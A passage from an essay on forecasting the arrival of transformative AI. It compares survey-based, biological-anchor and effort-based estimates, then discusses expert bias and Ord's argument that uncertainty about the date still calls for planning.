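|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts survey | about 20% | about 50% | about 70% |
| Cotra's biological anchors | more than 10% | about 50% (by 2055) | about 80% |
| How long and how hard people have tried | 8% | 13% | 20% |

The last method uses only how long people have worked on AI, how many researchers and how much computation have gone into it, and the fact that they hadn't yet succeeded. Someone in 2021 who moved half of the survey's weight to this method would have lowered their estimate of the chance of human-level AI by 2060 from 50% to about 32%. If they had distrusted the survey just as much but moved that weight to Cotra's model, their estimate would have stayed almost the same.

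Later dates seem to follow naturally from distrust, perhaps because "nothing has happened yet" feels like a neutral starting point. Turning that feeling into a forecast, as in the last row, takes assumptions that need as much defence as anyone else's. The resulting forecast still gave an 8% chance within 15 years. Karnofsky concluded from it that, because investment was growing so fast, transformative AI this century shouldn't be very surprising.

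Evidence that experts tend to err in one direction would be a good reason to adjust their dates, but there is some evidence for each direction. Optimists may be more likely to join the field, which suggests that its dates are too early. But the Forecasting Research Institute found that specialists and superforecasters both underestimated AI's scores on well-known tests. Neither point comes from Shanteau's conditions, which concern the likely size of experts' errors but not their direction.

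Ord worries that government ministers who hear how uncertain the arrival date is will feel free to pick whichever date they like. He compares them to a mayor who learns that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as before, because the experts also find it credible that the volcano won't erupt. Waiting for more certainty is no better, since the date will probably stay uncertain until AI is already transforming the world.

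Considering the whole range of possible arrival dates can support slow projects as well as urgent ones. Ord gives transformative AI about a one-in-five chance of arriving within five years. He once thought it was too late to write another book, because a book needs about five years to have much effect, but by this estimate the book would probably be in time. The same estimate implies that a government with no plan for the next five years is accepting about a one-in-five chance that it will need one.
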